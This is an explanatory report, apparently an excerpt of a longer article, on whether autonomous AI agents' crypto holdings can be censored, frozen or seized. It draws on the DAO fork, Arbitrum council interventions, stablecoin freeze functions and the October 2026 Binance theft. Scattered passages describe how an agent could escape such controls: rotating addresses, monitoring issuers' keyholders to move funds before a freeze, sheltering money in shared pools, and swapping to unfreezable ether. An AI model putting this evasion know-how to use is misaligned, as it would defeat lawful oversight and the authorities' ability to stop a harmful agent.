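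The main argument for FOCIL is that block building keeps concentrating in a few sophisticated companies. Jihoon Song, an Ethereum Foundation researcher, said in February 2026 that the pressure to concentrate grows as Ethereum scales and that FOCIL would prevent those companies from excluding transactions (DL News, *Ethereum devs lock-in controversial censorship resistance proposal for coming Hegota upgrade*). Supporters also point to ordinary users with urgent transactions. *FOCIL Readiness for Hegotá*, a post on a developers' forum, gives the example of a borrower who has to add collateral before a lender's contract sells the collateral already posted.

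Validators might not follow FOCIL if doing so cost them money. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* argues that validators depart from a protocol's intentions when compliance reduces their revenue, and cites their adoption of MEV-Boost despite the risk of censorship. It proposes an alternative in which a producer could leave a transaction out for one slot but would have to include it afterwards. FOCIL also makes an exception for full blocks, so a producer could keep a listed transaction out by filling the block with others. *Multiple Proposer Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2025) analyses a stricter version that requires listed transactions to be included even then.

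Other objections apply if FOCIL works. A validator that wants to avoid transactions from sanctioned addresses can currently use filtering relays. Under FOCIL, it would have to propose and vote for blocks containing such transactions whenever a committee member listed them, or accept the penalties for not taking part. FOCIL would also protect a harmful agent's payments as much as anyone else's.

### What a filter can do to an agent

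On Ethereum today, a filter would typically delay an agent's payment by seconds or minutes. Wahrstätter and colleagues note that Tornado Cash's contracts have no deadlines, so its users lost little by waiting. The same delay would hardly matter for an agent's monthly hosting bill, but it could ruin a trade or a bid in an auction.

A filter also has to recognise the transactions it is meant to exclude, which is easier when the money is in an immutable contract than when it is in an ordinary wallet. An agent that holds its own private key can move its money to a new address as soon as one transfer gets through, and whoever runs the filter then has to add that address. Every withdrawal from an immutable contract calls the same address, so the filter needs to list only one.

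An agent on a rollup is easier to block. Base's sequencer could start ignoring all of its ordinary transactions without warning. If the agent's developer had not prepared it for forced inclusion, it would be cut off until somebody helped it. A prepared agent could get its transactions in within 12 hours on Base or about a day on Arbitrum One, as long as the forced-inclusion rules and contracts don't change.

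## Can a chain's rules be changed to take or freeze an agent's money?

A chain's rules can be changed to take or freeze an agent's money without the agent's signature or any special function in the contract that holds the money. On Ethereum, most of the network has to cooperate, and it has done so once, in 2016. On the rollup Arbitrum One, nine people are enough, and they did it twice in 2026.

### How a hard fork rewrites a balance

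An Ethereum node's software takes money out of an ordinary account only when it receives a transaction with the owner's signature. But that requirement is itself part of the software, and developers can write a version with an exception:

```
at the start of block N:
  for each address in LIST:
    balance[REFUND] += balance[address]
    balance[address] = 0
```

Suppose the list contains the address of the ownerless Vault, where the agent has its 5 ether. At block N, every node running the new version moves that ether to the refund address. The nodes do this without calling Vault, so the conditions in `withdraw` are never checked. Vault's code stays the same, and its records still show that the agent has 5 ether, but Vault has no ether left to send.

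Each block also includes a fingerprint of the balances that result from it. A node with the old version still counts 5 ether in Vault, calculates a different fingerprint and rejects the block. If enough people keep the old version, two chains continue from the same history, and the agent still has its money on the old one. The value of that money depends on whether anyone wants coins on that chain.

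A soft fork is a milder change that makes the rules stricter in a way old software still accepts. The majority refusal described in the previous section works this way, and it can freeze money but not move it.

### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum, with members voting on investments instead of managers choosing them. A token sale in the spring of 2016 raised roughly 12 million ether, about a seventh of all ether at the time. On 17 June an attacker began draining the fund. When a member left, the contract sent out the member's ether before lowering the recorded balance, so a malicious contract could withdraw the same ether many times before the balance changed. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether this way, a little over 4% of the total supply.

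The DAO's own code then delayed the attacker. Money that left the fund first went into a "child DAO", a copy of the fund, and had to stay there for about four weeks. This gave Ethereum's developers time to respond, and they knew where the ether was.

Ethereum's developers first considered a soft fork, and Szilágyi (2016), in *DAO Wars*, asked the public for its views on it. Researchers soon found a serious weakness that would have let an attacker keep miners busy without paying fees. Miners would have had to run a transaction to find out whether it touched The DAO, and they couldn't charge for one they then rejected. IBTimes UK's *Soft fork vulnerability means a mining oligopoly cannot engage in censorship* reported that the remaining choice was a hard fork or no action.

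The Ethereum Foundation didn't want to decide whether to fork. Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork* that "no decision is the right one" and that no single entity could make the decision. The Foundation turned to an online poll with one vote per ether. About 87% of the votes favoured a hard fork, but they represented less than 6% of all ether. Bitcoin Magazine criticised the poll for closing in under 24 hours and pointed out that several people at the Foundation owned DAO tokens.

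On 20 July, at block 1,920,000, nodes with the new software moved about 12 million ether from The DAO and its child DAOs into a refund contract, where members could exchange 100 DAO tokens for about 1 ether. *EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017), the technical record of the fork, calls this an "irregular state change". Transactions and contracts worked as before, and only the balances of the accounts involved changed. The fork kept recent blocks and everyone's payments in them, so it wasn't a rollback, although people often call it one.

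*Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reports that roughly 85% of miners followed the new rules. The updated version of the most common Ethereum software also followed them, unless its user set a flag to oppose the fork. A minority kept the old chain running as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still had the stolen ether. Ethereum Classic's declaration of independence promised a blockchain free from "third party interference". The Foundation committed its resources to the forked chain six days after the fork. *Onward from the Hard Fork* (Buterin, 2016) gives two reasons for that decision: the poll and the new chain's adoption by applications and services.

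The fork took the money out of The DAO's contract without changing the contract's code, which shows that fixed code alone does not put money out of reach.

### Two rescues that Ethereum did not carry out

In November 2017 a user disabled 587 wallets made by Parity Technologies, a company that also developed one of the main programs for running an Ethereum node. The wallets were clones that all relied on one shared library, and nobody could redirect them to another. Parity had left the library without an owner. The user claimed ownership, apparently by accident, and triggered the self-destruct instruction, which then deleted a contract's code. This left the wallets with no working code for withdrawals, and about 514,000 ether has been stuck in them ever since.

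In April 2018 Afri Schoedon, a Parity employee, proposed EIP-999, a hard fork that would have put a repaired library at the old address. This was technically simpler than the DAO fork because the ether couldn't be moved, only one address needed new code, and nobody would have lost money.

The objections were political. Parity had made the mistake, and more than half of the frozen ether belonged to the foundation behind Polkadot, another blockchain that Parity was building. Many people also feared that a second rescue would make rescues routine or split the chain again. In a poll weighted by ether, about 55% of the votes were against the proposal and 39% were in favour. Parity said it did not intend to split the chain, and Ethereum's developers never included EIP-999 in a fork.

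The theft from the exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025 was much larger in dollars. Attackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea took almost $1.5 billion, including about 401,000 ether. They had tampered with the website Bybit's staff used to approve transfers, so the staff signed a transaction that handed over control of the wallet. Some prominent industry figures, including Arthur Hayes, a co-founder of the exchange BitMEX, called for Ethereum to reverse the theft.

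Tim Beiko, who coordinates protocol development at the Ethereum Foundation, explained why a fork like the one in 2016 would not work for the ether stolen from Bybit. Such a fork needs a fixed list of addresses, and operators need time to install it. The DAO's ether had been locked for weeks, but Bybit's attackers could spend theirs immediately and soon spread it over dozens of addresses. By the time operators had installed a fork, the attackers would have emptied the listed addresses, and the ether would have belonged to whoever had bought it.

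A true rollback would have avoided the problem of the list, but it would have cancelled every payment made on Ethereum since the theft. It also couldn't have reversed anything outside Ethereum. If an exchange had accepted a deposit of ether and paid out dollars, it would have lost the ether without getting the dollars back.

The political case was weak as well. Ethereum's software had worked correctly and the transaction had valid signatures. Bybit replaced the missing ether within days through loans and purchases, so its customers didn't need a rescue. The idea never became a formal proposal.

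These three cases suggest that Ethereum's users will rewrite balances only if the money stays in place long enough for a fork and the fork has broad support. The Parity proposal failed only because it lacked that support. The ether stolen from Bybit was about 0.3% of the supply, while the DAO attacker took over 4%, but a larger share would have been no easier to catch.

### Networks with a freeze built in

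Bybit later looked for chains where a freeze would have been easier. In November 2025 its research group, the Lazarus Security Lab, published a survey of the code of 166 networks. It found freezing functions in 16 of them and judged that another 19 could add one with small changes. The lab sorted the functions into three types:

- Some networks have a list of blocked addresses in their public source code, and adding an address takes a new software release. BNB Chain used such a list after a theft of about $570 million from its bridge in 2022.
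- On others, including Sui and Aptos, each validator keeps a list in a private settings file. This is faster, because validators can add an address without new software, but outsiders can't easily see who is on the list.
- A contract on the chain can also hold the list, in which case its administrator can block an address with a single transaction. The lab found only one example, HECO, a network started by the exchange Huobi.

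VeChain, which the lab placed in the first group, denied that it has a freezing function. It said that its code contained a check from December 2019, when a thief took about $6.6 million in tokens from its foundation and the community approved blocking the thief's addresses. It also said that the foundation cannot freeze accounts at will. Both sides accept that the network has blocked addresses, and they disagree mostly about who could use the check again.

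The count is weak evidence of how often freezes happen, and Bybit, as a recent victim of theft, had a stake in the subject. The count is also based on chains' code, so it can miss the power of users to change the rules. Ethereum had no freezing function in 2016, but its users still emptied The DAO by changing the chain's rules.

Sui's validators used private lists to freeze stolen funds in May 2025. On 22 May an attacker exploited an arithmetic error in Cetus, the largest exchange on Sui, and took about $220 million. The attacker had moved some $60 million to Ethereum before the validators added the attacker's two addresses to their lists, which froze the remaining $162 million. A transaction on Sui needed approval from validators with more than two thirds of the stake, the coins they had put up as a deposit, so validators with just over a third could block one. A permanent block on Ethereum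 takes a majority.

Returning the money required a change to the consensus rules. Validators and the people who had delegated stake to them approved it with about 91% of the stake in favour. The new software then treated two prepared transactions as if the attacker had authorised them, which moved the frozen tokens to a wallet whose keys Cetus, the Sui Foundation and a security firm held jointly. The seizure came a little over a week after the theft, and no minority kept an old version of the chain.

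### How Arbitrum moves ether without a key

Arbitrum One didn't need new node software. In April 2026 attackers stole about $292 million from a bridge belonging to KelpDAO, which issues rsETH, a token backed by ether. Part of the proceeds, 30,766 ether worth about $71 million, ended up at an address on Arbitrum One. Arbitrum's Security Council has twelve members, nine of whom can together replace the rollup's core contracts at once. Late on 20 April, New York time, it took the ether from that address. (The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) gives the New York date as 21 April, but The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) had appeared by half past midnight that day.)

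The Foundation's notice and Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) describe the method:

1. Arbitrum contributors prepare a transaction on Ethereum. Council members check it, and at least nine sign.
2. The transaction points the Delayed Inbox, which is a proxy, to a new logic contract with one additional function, `sendUnsignedTransactionOverride`.
3. The transaction calls this function, which creates a message that names the thief's address as its sender. The Inbox normally alters the sender's address on such messages so that nobody can pose as another user. The new function skips that step.
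4. The transaction points the Inbox back to its original logic contract. Ethereum carries out either all of these changes or none, so nobody else can use the function in the meantime.
5. Arbitrum One's nodes read the message, treat it as an instruction from the thief's account and transfer the ether to a holding address that ends in 0DA0.

The nodes follow their ordinary rules throughout, because Arbitrum One already accepts unsigned transactions from the Inbox and relies on the Inbox to identify the sender correctly. An agent that uses the Inbox to get past a sequencer that excludes its transactions therefore relies on a contract that the council can rewrite.

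The council used the method again at 00:08 UTC on 30 October, on money from the theft at the exchange Binance. It moved 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, the token whose holders govern Arbitrum, together worth about $31 million at the prices Basis Desk gave three days later. The method works on tokens as well as ether because the council, once it can act as the holder, can transfer any token the holder could have.

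A thief or an agent could not have prevented this by signing transactions in advance, because each signed transaction has a sequence number and the council's transactions used up the next numbers. The October address had also delegated its account to a contract's code, which made no difference.

Neither freeze involved money inside an immutable contract, and the same function might not work there without changes. Even then, an agent's ether on Arbitrum One would still be exposed, because it is backed by ether locked in contracts on Ethereum, which the council can also replace.

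The Inbox now has its original code, and only the event log on Ethereum shows that the code was changed and then restored. Someone who inspects only the current contracts would therefore miss both interventions.

### Seven weeks to give it back

In both cases the council left the decision about the money to ARB holders. The council could technically move it again with nine signatures, but the Foundation's notice requires a vote. A timetable on the voting site Goverland allows a week for discussion, a week for a preliminary vote, 3 days before the binding vote and 14 days for the vote itself. An approved change then waits 8 days on Arbitrum One, takes about a week to reach Ethereum and waits another 3 days there, for a total of about 49 days.

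On 25 April, developers of several affected projects asked for the KelpDAO ether to help restore the backing of rsETH, and the preliminary vote strongly supported them. On 1 May, people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea, which was widely blamed for the theft, served a restraining notice covering the ether. Their lawyer, Charlie Gerstein, addressed it to "Arbitrum DAO", the body of ARB holders, in the proposal's forum thread, *[Constitutional] AIP*.

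A week later a New York court allowed the binding vote to go ahead, and the Arbitrum Foundation then opened it. According to the amended proposal, Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026), the ether would go to Aave LLC, a company linked to a lending service affected by the theft. Aave LLC would have to hold the ether until the court made a further decision.

Delegates, who vote on behalf of other ARB holders, gave their reasons in the *[Constitutional] AIP* thread. L2BEAT's governance team voted in favour and didn't think the transfer would set a worrying precedent, since the court had permitted it but not ordered it. Another supporter wanted a standing policy for frozen money. A third delegate noticed that the prepared transaction would move about 0.05 ether less than the proposal stated. A developer suggested this was the fee, which had to come out of the holding address.

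Binance asked for the October money on 5 November. Its proposal uses the same temporary change to the Inbox, but with the holding address as the sender. At least half of the delegated ARB, and no less than 150 million, must take part in the vote, according to 蕃新聞's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reported that votes in favour had reached 160.6 million ARB by 2 December, enough to meet the threshold. Voting was due to close on 4 December, and any transfer would come at least 18 days later.

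Courts may further delay delivery of the frozen assets. An Abu Dhabi court issued an injunction on 18 November that names the Arbitrum Foundation among those holding frozen assets, and the proposal forbids delivery while a court order prevents it. Binance has offered to cover, without limit, the legal costs and liabilities of the Foundation, the council's members and Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum, according to Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets*. The offer suggests that the people who can intervene see doing so as a legal risk to themselves.

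### Are such funds controllable, or was agreement just unusually easy?

These cases make it hard to maintain that nobody else can take or freeze a native coin in self-custody. The law firm Travers Smith called the April decision surprising in *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, but the council repeated it six months later. People who consider the funds controllable can also point out that the method has now worked twice, so the next use needs little preparation.

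The opposite reading is that interventions happen only when nearly everyone involved wants them. In each successful case, the theft was obvious, the victims were asking for their money back, and the address was known. An agent that earned its ether lawfully and then used it to do harm would be a less clear case, because nobody could claim that the ether was theirs.

For Ethereum itself, this second reading seems right. The network was a year old in 2016, and much of its community had money in The DAO. The attacker took a share of all ether that would now equal about 5 million ether, worth more than $8 billion at early December prices. No agent is known to hold anywhere near that much. Ethereum has not carried out another such fork in the ten years since, even to rescue Parity's users, which would have taken no coins from anyone else.

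This argument is much less convincing for Arbitrum One, where only nine people have to agree. They don't need to persuade node operators. Users who object can't keep the old version the way Ethereum Classic's supporters did, because although they could copy the rollup's software and balances, the ether backing those balances would stay in the official contracts.

The Defiant's *Arbitrum Froze $70M of Stolen Funds. Was it Wrong?* summarizes the dispute over whether the council should have this power. Supporters say that a system able to recover stolen money should do so, and they stress that the council acted narrowly and left the next step to a vote. Opponents answer that a council that can freeze North Korean hackers' money can be forced to freeze anyone's. Several replies to the April notice, including some that praised the freeze, also complained that Arbitrum had published no criteria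 for using the power. The restraining notice gives the opponents some support, since it arrived within two weeks of the freeze and concerned ether that no court could easily have reached while the thieves held the only key.

Removing the power would have a drawback too. *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), another Arbitrum Foundation notice, reports that in May 2026 the council used its emergency powers to repair a bug in the contract that delays approved changes, and that no money was at stake. Without those powers, the repair would have had to go through the slow process.

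Any intervention has to happen before the money moves out of reach. Sui's validators caught roughly three quarters of what the Cetus attacker took, and Arbitrum's council caught about a quarter of the KelpDAO money, because the rest had already moved elsewhere. An agent with its own key could likewise move its ether to another chain in minutes. A treasury in an immutable contract may be slower to empty, particularly if the code limits withdrawals, which would make it more like The DAO's funds than the money stolen from Bybit.

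The agent would also need to know that it should move its money. A hard fork of Ethereum involves weeks of public argument and a software release that lists the affected addresses, so an agent that follows the news could withdraw before the fork takes effect. On Arbitrum One it would get no warning, because the council prepares its transactions in private and the Foundation announces them after the money has moved.

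## What can a stablecoin's issuer do to an agent's money?

Circle can freeze USDC without changing any code, because the token's contract already has a function for it. The contract for USDT, a larger stablecoin issued by Tether, has one too. By contrast, Arbitrum's Security Council had to replace a contract for the length of one transaction to take ether from a thief.

### A list inside the token contract

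A token contract is mainly a table of addresses and balances. The contracts for USDC and USDT also store a yes-or-no mark for each address, which the issuer can switch on. In simplified pseudocode, the relevant functions on Ethereum look like this:

```
transfer(from, to, amount):      // once `from` has authorised it
  require not blocked[from]
  require not blocked[to]        // USDC only
  balance[from] -= amount;  balance[to] += amount
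block(address):
  require caller == issuer;  blocked[address] = true
destroy(address):                // USDT only
  require caller == issuer and blocked[address]
  supply -= balance[address];  balance[address] = 0
```

Suppose Circle has blocked the agent that buys weather forecasts. The agent can still sign a payment, since signing happens on its own machine. But when the facilitator submits the payment to the USDC contract, the call fails at the first `require` because the agent's address is blocked. The agent's balance stays the same, and the website receives nothing. The agent also can't sell its USDC for ether or redeem it for dollars, because both begin with a transfer.

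The second check also stops anyone from paying a blocked agent in USDC. USDT's contract lacks this check, so customers could keep paying a blocked agent in USDT, but the agent couldn't spend any of it.

### Freezing, destroying and reissuing

An issuer can undo a freeze by removing the mark. Tether can also destroy the tokens at a blocked address and create the same number somewhere else. Neither step requires the holder's private key, so together they amount to a seizure. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes Tether doing this for users who had sent tokens to an unusable address by mistake. Tether has also used reissuance to return about 1.2 billion USDT from fraud and theft to owners and law enforcement, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack*.

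| Action | Circle (USDC) | Tether (USDT on Ethereum) |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze an address | Yes, for sending and receiving | Yes, for sending only |
| Destroy tokens at a frozen address | No such function in version 2.2 of the code | Yes |
| Create new tokens elsewhere | Yes, but the frozen ones still exist | Yes, in place of the destroyed ones |
| Pause all transfers | Yes | Yes |

The "no" in the table is not a permanent limit, since Circle could add such a function in an upgrade.

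### A third party to every contract

*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) describes one agent hiring another. The first agent deposits its payment in a smart contract, the second submits proof that it has done the work, and the contract releases the money. Xu concludes that the agents need "only trust in the contract's code and the blockchain's execution environment". This is true if the payment is in ether on Ethereum. If it is in USDC, both agents also depend on Circle, which can block the payment by freezing the payer's address before the deposit, or the contract's or the worker's address before the release.

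The same applies to a treasury. If the ownerless version of Vault held USDC instead of ether, Circle could stop the agent's withdrawals by blocking Vault's address. When the agent asked to withdraw $1,000 and met Vault's conditions, Vault would lower the agent's recorded balance and call the USDC contract to send the money. That call would fail because of the block, so Ethereum would reverse the whole transaction and the agent's recorded balance would return to $1,000. The agent would still hold its key, and nobody would have edited or paused Vault, but the agent couldn't use the money while the block lasted.

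### How much do agents rely on stablecoins?

Allen and colleagues describe the assets beneath x402 and similar standards as "overwhelmingly stablecoins", and measurements from 2026 support this. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) examined payments through known x402 facilitators on Base, Solana and Polygon for the analytics company TRM Labs, and found that USDC made up 99.6% of the $52.68 million paid since May 2025. Harvey, in *Who Pays the Agent?*, a report from the trading firm Keyrock, puts USDC's share at 98.6% of 176 million payments. Circle puts it at 99.3% of x402 volume, as PYMNTS reported in *Circle Wants AI Payments to Create an Entirely New Stablecoin Market*.

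Most of these payments probably don't come from AI agents buying things. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, over 280 days to June 2026. In 21% of them, the payer and the recipient were the same address or belonged to a closed loop that no money left. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets. Independent trade could account for between $188,000 and $20.3 million of the total value, and blockchain data can't narrow that range.

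Hodge removed payments that didn't look like commerce, which left $25.6 million, and then estimated that agents accounted for between 0.6% and 7.5% of it, or $150,000 to $1.9 million in well over a year. The lower figure may be too low because it excludes any agent that pays only one seller and isn't in a public registry.

The share of payments made in USDC is therefore much better established than the amount agents spend. That share would probably be similar for genuine agents, because nearly every seller in the x402 catalogue asks for USDC. But these figures cover only payments, and an agent may keep its savings in something else. Costanza's builder, for example, asked for donations in ether.

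Stablecoins suit agents partly because they are cheap to send. Harvey reports that 76% of x402 payments are below 30 cents, roughly the fixed fee for processing a card payment, while a stablecoin transfer on a rollup costs about a hundredth of a cent. Ether is as cheap to send, but Allen and colleagues point out that its price is less predictable. Harvey also warns that agents' payments in USDC depend on one company's reserves, regulatory standing and technology.

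### How much have the issuers frozen?

Tether reported in early November 2026 that it had frozen more than 7 billion USDT in total, including what it froze after the Binance theft. According to The Paypers, it froze about 1.6 billion of this, in more than 3,590 wallets, for the US Department of Justice, the Secret Service and the FBI. Freezes are now routine. On 9 November, for example, Tether used a single Ethereum block to freeze five addresses that held 24.35 million USDT, according to EconoTimes' *Tether Blocks Five Ethereum Addresses Holding 24.35 Million USDT* (2026).

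Circle has frozen far less than Tether. *StableAML* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate by Griffin and colleagues that Circle had frozen more than $1 billion in USDC, compared with over $4 billion in USDT frozen by Tether at that time.

Wu and colleagues found 2,418 blocked USDT addresses and 341 blocked USDC addresses in Ethereum's records up to August 2025. They removed addresses that the issuers had later unblocked, that belonged to shared services or that had never held the token, which left 1,990 for USDT and 123 for USDC. These held $1.41 billion in USDT and $108 million in USDC when the freezes took effect. The sums are lower than the estimates in *StableAML* at least partly because Wu and colleagues excluded those addresses and other blockchains.

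### On whose order?

The GENIUS Act, a US law signed in July 2025, requires stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze the coins they issue. An issuer must have the technical ability to carry out any "lawful order", and must carry it out. The Act defines a lawful order as a final and valid order under federal law, from a court or an authorised federal agency, to seize, freeze, burn or prevent the transfer of the issuer's stablecoins. The order must identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision and be open to review or appeal. Issuers must also be able to block, freeze and reject transactions that break federal or state law.

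Circle would apparently have to change its contract before it could obey an order to burn (destroy) USDC at somebody else's address. Foreign issuers also have these duties if they want access to the US market, because exchanges there may not offer a foreign stablecoin unless its issuer can and will obey lawful orders. The Act takes effect 120 days after the main federal regulators issue their final rules, and on 18 January 2027 at the latest.

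Harvey observes that the Act doesn't address payments between autonomous machines. This gap hardly affects freezes, because an order can specify an address whether a person or a program controls it.

The Act sets a minimum, and issuers already freeze funds without a public order. Of the 2,113 addresses that Wu and colleagues kept, only 41 were on the US Treasury's sanctions list, and another 139 appeared in public court records. Some of the rest may have involved sealed cases or private requests from the police. Tether says it follows the sanctions list and works with more than 360 law enforcement agencies in 73 countries. In April 2026 it froze $344 million at two addresses on information from US authorities, a day before the Treasury publicly linked them to Iran's central bank. Elem and Talmon note that Circle reserves the right in its terms of use to freeze USDC at "Blocked Addresses".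 An agent's owner may therefore learn of a freeze only when a payment fails.

### An issuer has to find the address and get there first

An issuer blocks addresses, so to block an agent it has to know which addresses the agent uses. Ling and colleagues counted 491,587 paying addresses on Base alone, and nothing in an x402 payment shows whether it came from an agent, a simple script or a person with several wallets. Public registries of agents exist, but Hodge reports that registration is voluntary and most participants don't use them.

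The freeze is also an ordinary transaction, so to stop the agent's next transfer it has to get into a block first. Tether's procedure can give the agent warning, because several keyholders must approve a freeze and the first step appears on the blockchain before the freeze takes effect. The agent can then try to move the money first, and both sides can pay block builders for priority.

Wu and colleagues found that 7.3% of the blocked USDT addresses and 18.7% of the blocked USDC addresses were already empty when the freeze took effect. They identified only nine cases in which USDT left an address in the last four minutes or so before a freeze, and none for USDC. The median amount in those nine cases was $3.8 million, and the last transfer typically came 72 seconds before the freeze. Much larger sums had left days or months earlier, some perhaps through ordinary spending. A program that continuously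 monitored Tether's keyholders could plausibly move its money within 72 seconds, unless a withdrawal limit prevented it.

### Money in a shared pool

An agent gets some protection from a freeze by depositing its stablecoins in a contract that also holds other people's money. If an agent has deposited 100,000 of the 10 million USDC in a lending pool, the USDC contract records only a single balance of 10 million at the pool's address, so Circle can't freeze the agent's 1% alone. Blocking the pool would also freeze the other depositors' 9.9 million.

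Circle could block the agent's own address instead. If the pool pays only the address that made the deposit, as Vault does, the USDC contract will reject the withdrawal and the agent's share will be stuck in the pool. If the pool lets depositors name another recipient, the agent can withdraw to a new address, and Circle would have to find and block that address too.

A shared contract protects an agent's money because the issuer is reluctant to harm other users, so the protection is weaker in a pool with few or no innocent depositors. Issuers have sometimes blocked shared contracts anyway, as Circle did with Tornado Cash's after the US sanctions of August 2022. Wu and colleagues had to remove blocked shared contracts from their data.

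An agent can also swap its USDC for ether on a decentralised exchange. The USDC stays in the exchange's pool, the agent gets a coin with no issuer, and Circle can't reverse the swap. Blocked addresses had sent $4.05 billion elsewhere before they were frozen. Wu and colleagues traced $112.6 million of this to decentralised exchanges and similar services, and $309 million to ordinary exchanges that check their customers' identity. Most of the remainder went to addresses they couldn't classify.

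### Stablecoins without a company behind them

Some stablecoins have no company that can block a holder. Users create DAI, the best known of these, by locking up other assets as collateral in smart contracts. But the collateral has included large amounts of USDC. If Circle blocked the contract that held it, holders could still transfer DAI freely, but part of its collateral would be out of reach and its price would probably fall. In March 2023, USDC dropped below a dollar because some of its reserves were in a failed bank, and DAI dropped with it.

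A stablecoin backed only by ether, such as LUSD, avoids this dependence. LUSD's contracts are immutable, but they still need a price feed for ether, and an agent with LUSD would usually have to exchange it before paying a seller who wants USDC.

### Why not just hold ether or bitcoin?

An agent could avoid issuers by keeping its money in ether or bitcoin, which no company can freeze through a token contract. This is a good objection to any claim that Circle or Tether can stop every agent that pays for things. The keyholders of a rollup such as Arbitrum One still have power over ether held there, but ether on Ethereum itself does not have that weakness.

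An agent can limit Circle's power over its money even if its suppliers set their prices in dollars and ask for USDC. It can keep its savings in ether and swap just enough for the next bill, using a new address each time. A freeze would then lock up only one payment, perhaps a few dollars. Small swaps are cheap on a rollup, and liquidity becomes a problem only for a very large treasury, because selling a lot of ether at once lowers the price the seller gets.

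Price risk is harder to avoid. PYMNTS reported that the cryptocurrency market had fallen by about 40% over the year to mid-2026. After a fall that large, a reserve meant to pay for twelve months of computing would cover only about seven. An agent can reduce this risk by holding a larger reserve or by earning money as it goes. It can avoid the risk by keeping its savings in USDC, but then Circle can freeze them.

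## Which stolen funds could be frozen after the Binance theft of October 2026?

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.4 billion in stablecoins and native coins from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. Issuers froze most of the stablecoins, but nobody froze the bitcoin or the ether on Ethereum. The thieves were people, not an AI agent, and the FBI and several analysts link them to North Korea. The theft is still an unusually good test of the layers because the same thieves held many kinds of asset on the same night.

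### The night of the theft

Binance first blamed an engineer's compromised laptop, which had let someone submit unauthorised withdrawals. It later described a months-long campaign involving a tampered developer tool, a fake job interview and compromised internal AI tools, according to The Block's *Elliptic says Binance hackers swapped stolen tokens for $124M in bitcoin* (2026). Binance found no evidence that a private key had leaked. The thieves had apparently reached the systems that sign withdrawals, so they didn't need to copy the keys.

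The analytics company TRM Labs reconstructed the sequence from blockchain data, and ITWeb's *Binance hit by $6.3bn crypto-currency hack* quotes TRM's timeline. The last three entries below come from other sources. All times are UTC.

- 20:05 to 20:09: Five Binance wallets send 233.46 million XRP, the native coin of the XRP Ledger, to a single address.
- Shortly after 20:10: Binance wallets on Solana and the rollup Optimism start sending funds.
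- 20:20: A Binance wallet sends 18,270 bitcoin, which the thieves immediately begin splitting into smaller amounts.
- By 20:22: A wallet on the Tron blockchain sends 612.7 million USDT and 46.4 million TRX, Tron's native coin.
- About 20:35: Tether has frozen the USDT it could catch, if the 30 minutes it reports run from the first transfers.
- 23:56: The last related outflow leaves Binance, by the count of the data company Bitquery.
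- 00:08: Arbitrum's Security Council takes the ether and ARB that the thieves hold on Arbitrum One.

TRM Labs says most of the money moved in about 20 minutes, while Bitquery tracked outflows over almost four hours. Fakti's *Unprecedented attack on Binance* points out that these figures are compatible, because smaller transfers continued after most of the money had gone.

### Who could freeze what

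The table combines TRM Labs' counts with later reports. The stablecoin amounts are those that issuers froze or that a court case covers, so they exclude tokens the thieves had already exchanged.

| Asset | Amount | Who could act | What they did | What stayed out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USDT | Over $1.57 billion | Tether | Froze it, within 30 minutes by Tether's account | USDT exchanged before the freeze |
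| USDC | Over $800 million at first count; over $1.1 billion in a US lawsuit | Circle | Froze at least the first amount by the next day | Any USDC exchanged before the freeze |
| USD1 | About $27 million | World Liberty Financial | Froze it by the next day | No figure |
| Ripple's stablecoin | Part of a $2.67 billion total for all four issuers | Ripple | Froze it by the next day | No figure |
| Ether and ARB on Arbitrum One | 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB | Arbitrum's Security Council | Moved both to a holding address, about four hours after the theft began | None of this amount |
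| POL on Polygon | 46.63 million POL | Polygon's block producers | Blocked transfers; a hard fork to return the coins was proposed | None, while the block holds |
| Ether on Ethereum | Over 420,000 ether | Ethereum's users, by a hard fork | No freeze | All of it |
| Bitcoin | 18,270 bitcoin | Bitcoin's users, by a rule change | No freeze | All of it |
| XRP | 233.46 million XRP | The XRP Ledger's users, by a rule change | No freeze | All of it |

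Stablecoins made up about 99% of the $2.7 billion that TRM Labs counted as frozen. The council's intervention on Arbitrum One accounted for about 1%, mostly because the thieves had little money there.

The amount for Ripple's stablecoin is uncertain. Subtracting the first figures for the other three issuers from $2.67 billion leaves about $270 million, but much of that may be USDC. The US Justice Department is suing for more than $1.1 billion in stolen USDC, about $300 million more than Circle's first count.

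Ripple could freeze its stablecoin but not the stolen XRP. People associate the company closely with XRP, but it is a native coin.

The thieves left the XRP at its first address for at least a few hours and left most of the bitcoin untouched for weeks. A faster response would have made no difference to these coins, because nobody could freeze them. Speed mattered for USDT, since Tether could freeze only the tokens the thieves still held.

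### Why the totals differ

Early reports put the frozen amount between $2.7 billion and $3 billion. The figures differ mostly because of what each count included and when it was made. Elliptic, another blockchain analysis company, published two of the later counts.

| Count | Date | Stolen | Frozen | Still held by the thieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM Labs | 29–30 October | $6.36 billion | About $2.7 billion | About $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin |
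| Bitquery | Early on 30 October | About $5.9 billion, if the next two figures cover everything | About $2.7 billion | About $3.2 billion |
| Binance | 30 October | About $6.3 billion | About $3 billion | No figure |
| Elliptic | 6 November | $6.43 billion | $2.85 billion | $3.11 billion |
| Elliptic | 20 November | No new figure | $2.85 billion | About $2.35 billion |

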